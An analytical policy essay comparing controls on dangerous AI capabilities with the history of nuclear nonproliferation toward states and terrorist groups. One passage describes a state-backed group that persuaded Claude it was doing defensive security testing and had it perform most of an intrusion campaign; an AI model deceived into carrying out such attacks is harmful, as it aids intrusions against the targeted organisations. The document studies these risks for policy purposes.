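# Keeping Dangerous AI Capabilities from States and from Non-State Actors

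## Two questions about who can be denied dangerous AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can help its users break into computer networks, and many researchers worry that it can also help them make biological weapons. Governments and AI companies therefore try to prevent some actors from obtaining dangerous AI capabilities, an approach called denial. For example, the United States restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China, and companies guard their best models against theft and close the accounts of customers who use them to plan attacks. Denial differs from deterrence, which makes an actor afraid to use a capability it already has, and from defence, which reduces the harm an attack does.

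Asking whether denial can work raises two separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether controls can stop a rival government from acquiring AI as good as the best in the world. The second is whether controls can stop non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal organisations and individuals who act without a government's direction, from acquiring AI that would help them do serious harm.

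China's position shows why. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Even if US controls account for the whole gap, it might help the American military but would hardly hinder a ransomware gang, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested one of them, GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four to seven months before it, and safeguards hardly hindered the testers. A long attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network cost roughly $46. A model some months behind the best may be enough for a gang to extort a hospital with weak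 security.

Conversely, measures that stop non-state actors can fail against states. A company might guard its models well enough to keep them from any criminal gang and still lose them to a foreign intelligence service. Identity checks that turn away a would-be poisoner don't stop a government with its own laboratories and chips.

### Chips, weights and access

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it, and software corrects the numbers after each mistake. The finished numbers are the model's weights. The total calculation this takes is the training compute, which largely determines how many chips and how much money the developer needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first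 stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Owning the hardware costs more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) values a cluster of 100,000 chips at three to five billion dollars and puts its power demand at roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

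A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Models lose this status as better ones appear, but they can still do everything they did before.

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on far less hardware than training required. If the developer keeps the file and sells access to the model, users send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. The operator of a hosted model like this can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the file instead, the model is open-weight. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses those controls, because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

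Distillation lets a developer who can only use a model transfer some of its ability to a model of their own. The developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on them, without needing the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models but object when competitors distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger teacher.

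### Four routes to a capability

An actor who wants a capability can train a model that has it, steal one, download one, or use one through a service. Distillation combines two of these routes, since the distiller uses one model through a service to train another. Actors differ greatly in how easily they can use each route.

| Route | Major power (US or China) | Small state | Rich criminal organisation | Lone individual |
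|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Yes, at the frontier | Not at the frontier; can adapt open-weight models | Probably not at the frontier; can adapt open-weight models | No; can adapt small open-weight models |
| Steal | Plausible, even against good security | Depends on its hackers and spies | Possible where security is weak or an employee helps | Unlikely, except for an employee with access |
| Download | Yes | Yes | Yes, on bought or rented servers | Yes, though the largest models need rented servers |
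| Use through a service | Yes, its own or a foreign one under false names | Yes, until the operator or its government cuts access | Yes, until the operator notices | Yes, until the operator notices |

Training a frontier model is the route open to the fewest actors. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski find no other state credibly on a path to an independent frontier model. A rich criminal organisation might find a few hundred million dollars, but it would be much harder to spend the money on tens of thousands of chips, a small city's worth of electricity and a staff of scarce researchers without anyone noticing.

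The entries for theft are based more on judgement than on documented cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some developers have committed to security that would stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, which is a small obstacle for a major power and a larger one for an individual.

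Being able to download open-weight models narrows the gap in AI capabilities between large and small actors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a small state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build the infrastructure to run capable open-weight models for its government and critical services. Modest uses cost much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes countries and organisations without GPUs running smaller versions on conventional servers. Open-weight models are somewhat behind the best models, though the size of the lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

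What does closing one route achieve? Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model. Suppose that each route brings an actor an adequate substitute for a withheld model at some constant rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ(train) + λ(steal) + λ(download) + λ(use)

Closing one route to a capability removes only that route's rate from the total. In an invented example, a major power would train an equivalent model at a rate of 1 a year, steal one at 0.5 and download one at 0.5. The total rate is 2 a year, so the average wait is six months. A ban on publishing weights removes the 0.5 for downloading, which lengthens the wait to eight months. A lone individual might have a rate of 0.5 for downloading and 0.05 for all other routes combined, which gives an average wait of about 22 months. The same ban would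 leave only the 0.05 and lengthen the wait to 20 years.

Commey also calculates how much publishing a model adds to an actor's expected capability t years later. The amount is q·e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that actor and e^(−λt) is the chance that the actor would still have lacked a substitute. Commey assumes that λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, so publication adds about 39 per cent of q after one year. For an opportunist whose λ is close to zero, it adds nearly all of q.

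These rates are unmeasured assumptions. Whether a substitute is "adequate" depends on the task, since a model may be good enough to find a software flaw but not to run a whole intrusion. Independence also fails in one important respect, because the individual can download only what some company has already trained and published. A control aimed at Beijing that slows Chinese laboratories may therefore delay the individual as well.

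### Strategic advantage and mass-casualty harm

Arguments for denial draw on two different fears. One is that a rival state will gain a strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring rival states and denying terrorists dangerous AI, gives examples of what that advantage could be: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys another country's critical infrastructure, or a system that locates submerged nuclear submarines and so weakens the threat of retaliation. The other fear is mass-casualty harm, meaning thousands or more deaths from one attack or accident, whoever causes it. Terrorists might cause such harm with an engineered virus, and so might a government's weapons laboratory, on purpose or through a leak.

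An advantage is relative, and a six-month lead may or may not decide a conflict. Expert help with a pathogen is a fixed capability, equally dangerous whether or not better models exist elsewhere. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses this difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to separate "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". She argues that chip export controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce how many actors can build the giant clusters that frontier training needs. Fixed capabilities also take less compute over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

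Toner considers the objection that this line is too sharp. Defenders can use a frontier model against attackers who have an older one, so relative position matters for mass-casualty harm as well. This seems right for some threats. A software company with early access to the best model can find and patch flaws in its products before a comparable open-weight model appears, provided that it works quickly and its customers install the patches. A head start is less reassuring when defenders need a vaccine that takes longer to develop and distribute than the head start lasts.

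The two fears are easy to conflate. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation justify it by the danger of misuse but, when pressed, turn out to worry at least as much about AI escaping human control, and to want measures such as keeping China from stealing American models. Preventing such theft may be sensible, but how much it hinders terrorists depends on which models they can already download.

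Rival states can also share a fear of non-state actors while competing with each other over AI. Chan argues in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese authors, that both governments have an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their own infrastructure and public, however fiercely they compete. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, wants the two countries to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities without constraining each other's development. It is hard to imagine them striking a similar bargain over which country should lead in AI.

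### State-backed hackers and pariah states

Some actors are hard to classify as either state or non-state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the group used ordinary commercial accounts, persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group counts as a state actor because a government backed it, but it gained access in a way that any fraudster could have. A provider that screens accounts may therefore be dealing with an intelligence service without knowing it.

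Other states resemble criminals in their means or their conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues group terrorists and "small pariah states" together as "rogue actors". The grouping makes sense for training and downloading models, since a poor, isolated government is no more able than a cartel to build a frontier cluster. North Korea's hackers even steal cryptocurrency for the state, much as a criminal group would for itself. But a pariah state also has territory, laboratories that no police force will raid and, unlike most terrorists, a capital city that other governments can threaten. The grouping hides these differences, which matter a good deal when a capability requires a laboratory as well as a model.

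Nine states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group does, which suggests that the two questions may have different answers. Denial may fail against determined governments and still work against everyone else. AI may not follow that pattern. Toner compares it to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough to put its owner under suspicion.

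## Nuclear weapons and states: why nine countries have them

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and had no rival for four years, a shorter monopoly than American intelligence expected. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after that report. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel secretly built a weapon in 1967 and has never officially admitted it. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. South Africa had six weapons but decided in 1989 to dismantle them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil after 1991.

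Forecasters in the 1960s expected many more than nine countries to acquire nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, of September 1961, that a number of countries could meet the general requirements for a bomb, and that without effective international controls even a country with no uranium of its own could probably get some. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that in March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. A month earlier Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many others to follow as the cost fell.

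Only China and Israel met the 1973 date. India was a year late and South Africa several years late, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built a weapon. Pakistan and North Korea built weapons although they were not among the eight and were much poorer than most of them. The forecasters had a fair idea of which countries could build a bomb but were worse at judging which governments would build one.

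### What each restraint did

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making these materials is the hardest part of building one. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The usual way to enrich uranium is to pass it as a gas through thousands of spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the proportion of uranium-235 slightly. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically. Both methods require large, specialised plants, which is also why terrorists struggle to get a bomb. Controls on the equipment resemble the later American controls on AI chips.

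Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The states that had already tested weapons promised not to help others get them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire weapons, and in return could expect help with civilian nuclear power. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil also stayed out, and several of them had active weapons programmes. Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence. The treaty now has 191 signatories, but members may leave on three months' notice, and they may enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes. A government can therefore come very close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty.

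Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and compare what they find with the government's records. They cannot physically stop a government from taking the material, but they can warn other governments in time to react. In the early decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. In the 1990s they discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq and hidden plutonium work in Romania and North Korea. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. About 140 states have accepted it.

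India's 1974 nuclear explosion led exporting countries to tighten their controls. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. That year exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and some of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. Under pressure from American diplomats, South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France cancelled the sale of one to Pakistan in 1978.

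Security guarantees gave states less reason to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. A protector can also threaten to leave, as the United States did in the 1970s to stop South Korea's weapons programme. The United States also pressed Taiwan to stop, but Taiwan's programme ended for good only in 1988, after one of its senior scientists defected to the United States.

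Sanctions have a mixed record against governments that had already committed to building nuclear weapons. Sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from restarting its programme after 1991, but the American government did not realise how well they had worked until after it invaded in 2003. Sabotage and bombing have delayed nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into enriching uranium in secret. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed there in 2007.

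### Pakistan and the Khan network

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's programme in January 1972, a few weeks after the country lost a war with India. He once said that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get a bomb. His scientists first counted on plutonium, so the French cancellation was a setback, but by then they had another route to a bomb.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. His employer let him translate confidential centrifuge documents. After India's test he wrote to Bhutto offering his help. Around the end of 1975 he went home with copies of the designs and, perhaps just as valuable, a list of the firms that made the parts.

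From 1976 Khan ran the laboratory that built an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Exporters would have refused an order for complete centrifuges, so his agents bought the parts separately: metal tubes, vacuum valves, and the inverters that control a motor's speed. Many of these had ordinary industrial uses and were not on any export control list. The agents bought through front companies and misstated who the customer was. When officials noticed a purchase and tightened the rules, the agents looked for another supplier or bought components that Pakistan could use to make the part itself.

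Politics helped Pakistan acquire nuclear weapons. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment plant, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan as a base for arming the Afghan resistance. Western officials also believe that China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design. By the time the United States reimposed sanctions in 1990, Pakistan could already make a weapon. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India held a new round of tests.

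By then Khan was also selling nuclear technology. In 1987 his associates sold Iran centrifuge drawings and sample parts. North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant with thousands of machines, and also got a bomb design. A workshop in Malaysia made parts and traders in Dubai shipped them, so customers no longer had to get past European export officials. Historians still dispute how much Pakistan's military leaders knew or approved.

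British and American intelligence agents had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him.

Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against this network. That seems right for Libya, which had money and a supplier willing to sell it almost everything, but few engineers who could make the machines work. It never had a running plant. Iran did have such engineers, and after starting with copies of Khan's centrifuges, it designed better ones. The theft of a few documents in the Netherlands therefore still matters fifty years later.

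### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to examine two waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

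In 1994 North Korea made a deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework. It froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon under inspection, and in exchange the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The freeze lasted eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment with help from the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted it in October 2002, the oil deliveries stopped, and that December North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. It then separated plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and in October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test, with a yield of less than a kiloton. By 2017 it had tested five more times.

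Supplier controls could do little to stop North Korea, because it mined its own uranium and had built its own reactor from an old British design. Force was a poor option because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. The Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear site in 1994 but chose to negotiate. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, which limited how far sanctions could go.

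The Agreed Framework had one lasting effect on the size of North Korea's arsenal, though critics see it as a bribe that the country took while it cheated. In 1994 North Korea was building two larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and it never finished either.

### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

Iran remains a member of the NPT and has no known nuclear weapon. An exile group exposed its secret enrichment plant in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes what followed. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work. When Iran refused, the council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on the programme. After the deal broke down and talks to restore it failed, the sanctions returned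 in 2025.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes every Iranian enrichment plant but one as destroyed or badly damaged. Iran declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA last year, but no inspector has ever seen it. Iran has also kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency last estimated Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of the first day of the bombing. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency cannot establish where the uranium is now or how much is left.

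The bombing therefore removed much of Iran's known capacity and left other governments able to see much less of what remains. It may also have strengthened the case within Iran for building a bomb. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of treaty membership an "unavoidable necessity". A week earlier, the head of Iran's National Security Council had said that there was no decision to change nuclear doctrine. RIA Novosti's *Iran has prepared several bills on leaving the NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament have drafted legislation to leave the treaty and are waiting for the leadership to decide. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iranian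 diplomats told the IAEA that talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens new attacks.

The wider system has trouble responding. The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council again, but Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there. In May, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) puts much of the blame on a sentence about Iran that the American delegation insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president called the failure disastrous, which may be too strong, since members still expressed general support for the treaty and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

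### Did controls keep the number small, or did most states not want the bomb?

Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states mostly to choice. The great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits, decided against nuclear weapons, and kept to that decision.

Export controls alone do not explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The best evidence is the number of countries that could have built one and have not. About two dozen have enough nuclear technology to shorten the path to a weapon, and Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium. Sweden had reactors, its own uranium and years of research on weapons design, but it gave up in the 1960s, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the "trigger list" of controlled nuclear exports existed. Argentina and Brazil both learned to enrich uranium although exporters refused to help them. They opened their plants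 to each other's inspectors in 1991, after civilian governments had replaced military rule and their rivalry had faded. South Africa built six weapons under international embargoes, then dismantled them as the Cold War ended and white minority rule neared its end. Outsiders did not take the capability away in any of these cases.

Other cases suggest that the controls worked. Libya sought a bomb for about thirty years and Iraq spent heavily on one, but both failed. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop the programmes they had begun. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more states with the potential and incentive to follow, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired weapons since then. This comparison is only suggestive, because alliances and the norm against nuclear weapons also grew stronger in those years.

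The two explanations are hard to separate, because how much a government wants a bomb depends partly on the difficulty and penalties it expects. If export controls mean that a programme will take fifteen years and invite sanctions, a cabinet may drop the idea at its first meeting, and historians will record that the country never wanted nuclear weapons. Sanctions will therefore look weak if they are judged only by the countries under them, because those are the governments that the threat did not deter.

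The common claim that controls cannot stop a *determined* state is also circular, because it is easy to call Pakistan determined because it succeeded and forget how hard Iraq tried. A safer claim is that controls greatly delayed every late starter. The United States went from a full-scale programme to a bomb in about three years, with wartime money and no working example to copy. Pakistan had stolen designs and still needed more than a decade. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and has no known weapon almost forty years later. American intelligence concluded that it stopped designing a bomb in 2003, so some of that delay was its own choice.

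Denial slowed the states that wanted nuclear weapons and stopped some of them, but it failed against two poor countries whose governments were willing to accept the hardship. The number of nuclear states stayed at nine largely because so few governments tried to get the weapons. AI developers and governments cannot expect similar restraint with advanced AI. As Robichaud notes, AI has widespread civilian uses and promises enormous benefits. A country loses little in daily life by going without nuclear weapons, but few governments would willingly go without advanced AI.

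## Nuclear weapons and terrorists: why no group has built or bought one

No terrorist group is publicly known to have had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. At least two groups tried. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, sought a warhead in Russia in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda began trying to buy uranium in Sudan at about the same time. Both had money and a safe place to work, and some very poor governments have built a bomb.

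### Three physicists and a library

Terrorists may have failed to build a nuclear weapon because they did not know how to design one. In the 1960s the United States tested whether people could design one without access to secrets. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only open publications. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know what the next country to seek a bomb could manage without secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, reports that the physicists had to avoid classified information and that a supervising committee dealt with them only in writing, so that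 its members' reactions could not give anything away. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design.

Many retellings overstate how certain it is that the design would have worked. A State Department notice called it workable, and Dobson remembered a senior Livermore scientist saying that the explosion would have been of the same order as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein is doubtful. He points out in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that, in the few sentences censors left legible, the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with the physicists' numbers and thought their confidence in the yield unwarranted. An uncertain yield would worry a terrorist less than a government that wanted a reliable weapon, since an explosion much weaker than Hiroshima's could still kill a great many people.

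James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, told officials that the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and that not just any three could have done it. He also thought that blueprints convey much less than their designers understand. Weapons designers learn a good deal through practice and from colleagues, so a group starting from nothing would struggle even with good instructions. Design is therefore a real obstacle for terrorists, but a few talented recruits might overcome it.

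The experiment's budget suggested that producing plutonium was a bigger obstacle than designing the bomb, which had taken three people. Livermore's staff estimated that the imaginary country would need about $60 million (something like $600 million today) for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred employees.

### A material that owners can count

A terrorist group could hardly run the plants that make highly enriched uranium or plutonium without the government there noticing, so it has to get material or a finished weapon that a state has already made. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* concludes that every route such a group could take to a bomb depends on something a state does or fails to do.

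This leaves a limited number of places to guard. Staff can weigh the material, lock it up and check later that none is missing. Recovering stolen material is much harder. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, stress that the quantity needed for a bomb is small and difficult to detect in transit, so most of the protection has to go into preventing theft.

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. The 145 participating states report voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only about 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material, and the number of such incidents has declined over the long term. Most of the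 lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which could contaminate a street but not cause a nuclear explosion. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts over the same period. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents.

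Material usable in a bomb makes up a tiny part of these figures. Bunn and colleagues cite an IAEA count of 13 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and three with plutonium from 1993 to 2014. Most involved only grams. The latest seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994, according to Physics Today, and no reported seizure was large enough for a bomb.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much material is missing, because the database contains only what somebody noticed and chose to report. In 2011 police in Moldova caught smugglers who were selling highly enriched uranium and claimed to have nine kilograms. The police believed the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, was still free. The seized uranium closely resembled samples from Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. Bunn and colleagues infer that smugglers have held a stolen stock of unknown size since the 1990s.

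Counting nuclear material also helps only if someone acts when some is missing. Two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the 1970s and stayed missing for twenty years. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) asks why the IAEA did not search for them more vigorously. One rod turned up in 1998, when Italian criminals agreed to sell it for about $12.6 million to undercover police posing as agents of a Middle Eastern buyer. It held only a few hundred grams of uranium, too weakly enriched to be of much use in a weapon.

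If the main obstacle is getting the material, better information should help a would-be builder only a little. In *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed weapons specialists about what AI might change over the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI would make nuclear work more efficient without making nuclear weapons more accessible.

### What Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried

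Aum recruited more than 300 scientists, though RAND found no clear case of a nuclear physicist among them. Its best hope was to buy a weapon. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, guards at nuclear sites were badly paid, and Aum may have had as many as 35,000 followers in Russia. In 1992 its leader, Shoko Asahara, took a delegation to Moscow and met senior politicians. Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. Aum also recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists, according to American congressional investigators. Another senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia eight times in 1994 and kept a notebook that included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. The notebook also mentions $15 million, but nobody has established whether a seller ever quoted that price.

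No one sold Aum a weapon or the material for one. Russia's nuclear energy minister would not meet its representatives. RAND suggests that Russian officials may have suspected the cult of working for a foreign intelligence service, or may have feared the consequences of arming a foreign sect. Aum had meanwhile bought a sheep farm in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium. It found little, and Australia refused to let key members back into the country. Even with more ore, Aum had no means of enriching it. The cult used chemical weapons instead, because they were much further along and Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995.

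Al-Qaeda first tried to buy nuclear material. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified that in 1993 the group was ready to pay $1.5 million for uranium on offer near Khartoum, though he did not know whether the sale went through. Other sellers cheated the group by offering low-grade reactor fuel or "red mercury", a supposed bomb ingredient that does not exist. After moving to Afghanistan, Osama bin Laden consulted Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a veteran of Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme. Bin Laden said he could get radioactive material from Uzbek militants, but Mahmood reportedly told him it was unsuitable for a bomb.

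Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda got. After the 2001 invasion, allied forces and journalists found papers in Kabul, including a bomb design that the physicist David Albright judged unworkable. An American official told the *New York Times* that the group could not have built a bomb even with real plans. Bunn and colleagues, drawing partly on later accounts by intelligence officers, describe a more serious effort. They write that the programme reported directly to bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and had tested conventional explosives in the desert. In 2002 and 2003, after losing Afghanistan, al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons.

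According to both accounts, al-Qaeda did not have the material for a bomb. Controls on material may not be the only reason it failed to build one, since the invasion of Afghanistan ended its work before anyone could see where it would lead. Albright (2002) thought the group's technical abilities were limited but expected that it would eventually have acquired nuclear weapons had it stayed in Afghanistan.

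### Would a state give terrorists a bomb?

A friendly government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon, and fear of this was one of the main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, argue that no government would do it. They reason that a leader who did not mind retaliation could attack directly, so the only leaders who would use terrorists are those hoping to avoid it. Such a leader would hand over a bomb only with a good chance of staying anonymous, and they think the chance is poor.

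Lieber and Press draw their evidence from ordinary terrorism. Investigators identified the perpetrators of about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 or more people. They did so in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. Once the group is known, identifying its sponsor should be fairly easy, because few groups have more than one or two state sponsors and a government would trust a nuclear attack only to a group it had worked with for years. When Lieber and Press wrote, they counted Pakistan as the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to build one.

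The figure of 36 out of 37 measures how often investigators identified the group, which is easier than proving that a government backed it, and nobody has ever had to trace a nuclear attack. But attribution doesn't have to be certain to deter a ruler, who would be betting the regime's survival on escaping the largest criminal investigation in history.

This argument is weaker where no ruler makes the decision. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, agrees with most of it but notes that it assumes the material comes from a state rather than from an individual such as A. Q. Khan. Khan's known customers were all governments, but someone else in a similar job might be less selective about buyers, or might share the terrorists' cause. Bunn and colleagues describe a man who worked in sensitive areas of a Belgian nuclear power plant and then left to fight for jihadists in Syria. In 2015 Belgian police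 found that people involved in the Paris attacks had secretly filmed the home of a senior official at a research centre that held highly enriched uranium, though investigators never established why.

Fear of punishment can still help prevent theft indirectly, because a government that expects to be blamed for a stolen bomb has good reason to guard its stock. One reader of Lieber and Press's essay suggested that a government could hand over a bomb and escape punishment by blaming a rogue officer. Press replied that no ruler would gamble everything on the mercy of furious enemies. The reply seems right, but it assumes that the victims would punish a government even if the bomb might really have been stolen. If they were likely to forgive a real theft, the excuse would be more likely to work, and governments would have less reason to pay for good security.

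A collapsing state is even harder to deter, since there may be no government left to threaten. Press accepts that a bomb could reach a rogue commander if a regime fell, and says the study did not assess this. The fall of the Soviet Union is the only real test so far. There is no good evidence that terrorists obtained a Soviet warhead, but a burst of thefts of nuclear material followed.

Governments tried to close some of these gaps by law. In April 2004, two months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to criminalize such attempts, account for and protect the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it binds India, Israel and Pakistan, and it targets private dealers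 like those Khan used in Dubai and Malaysia.

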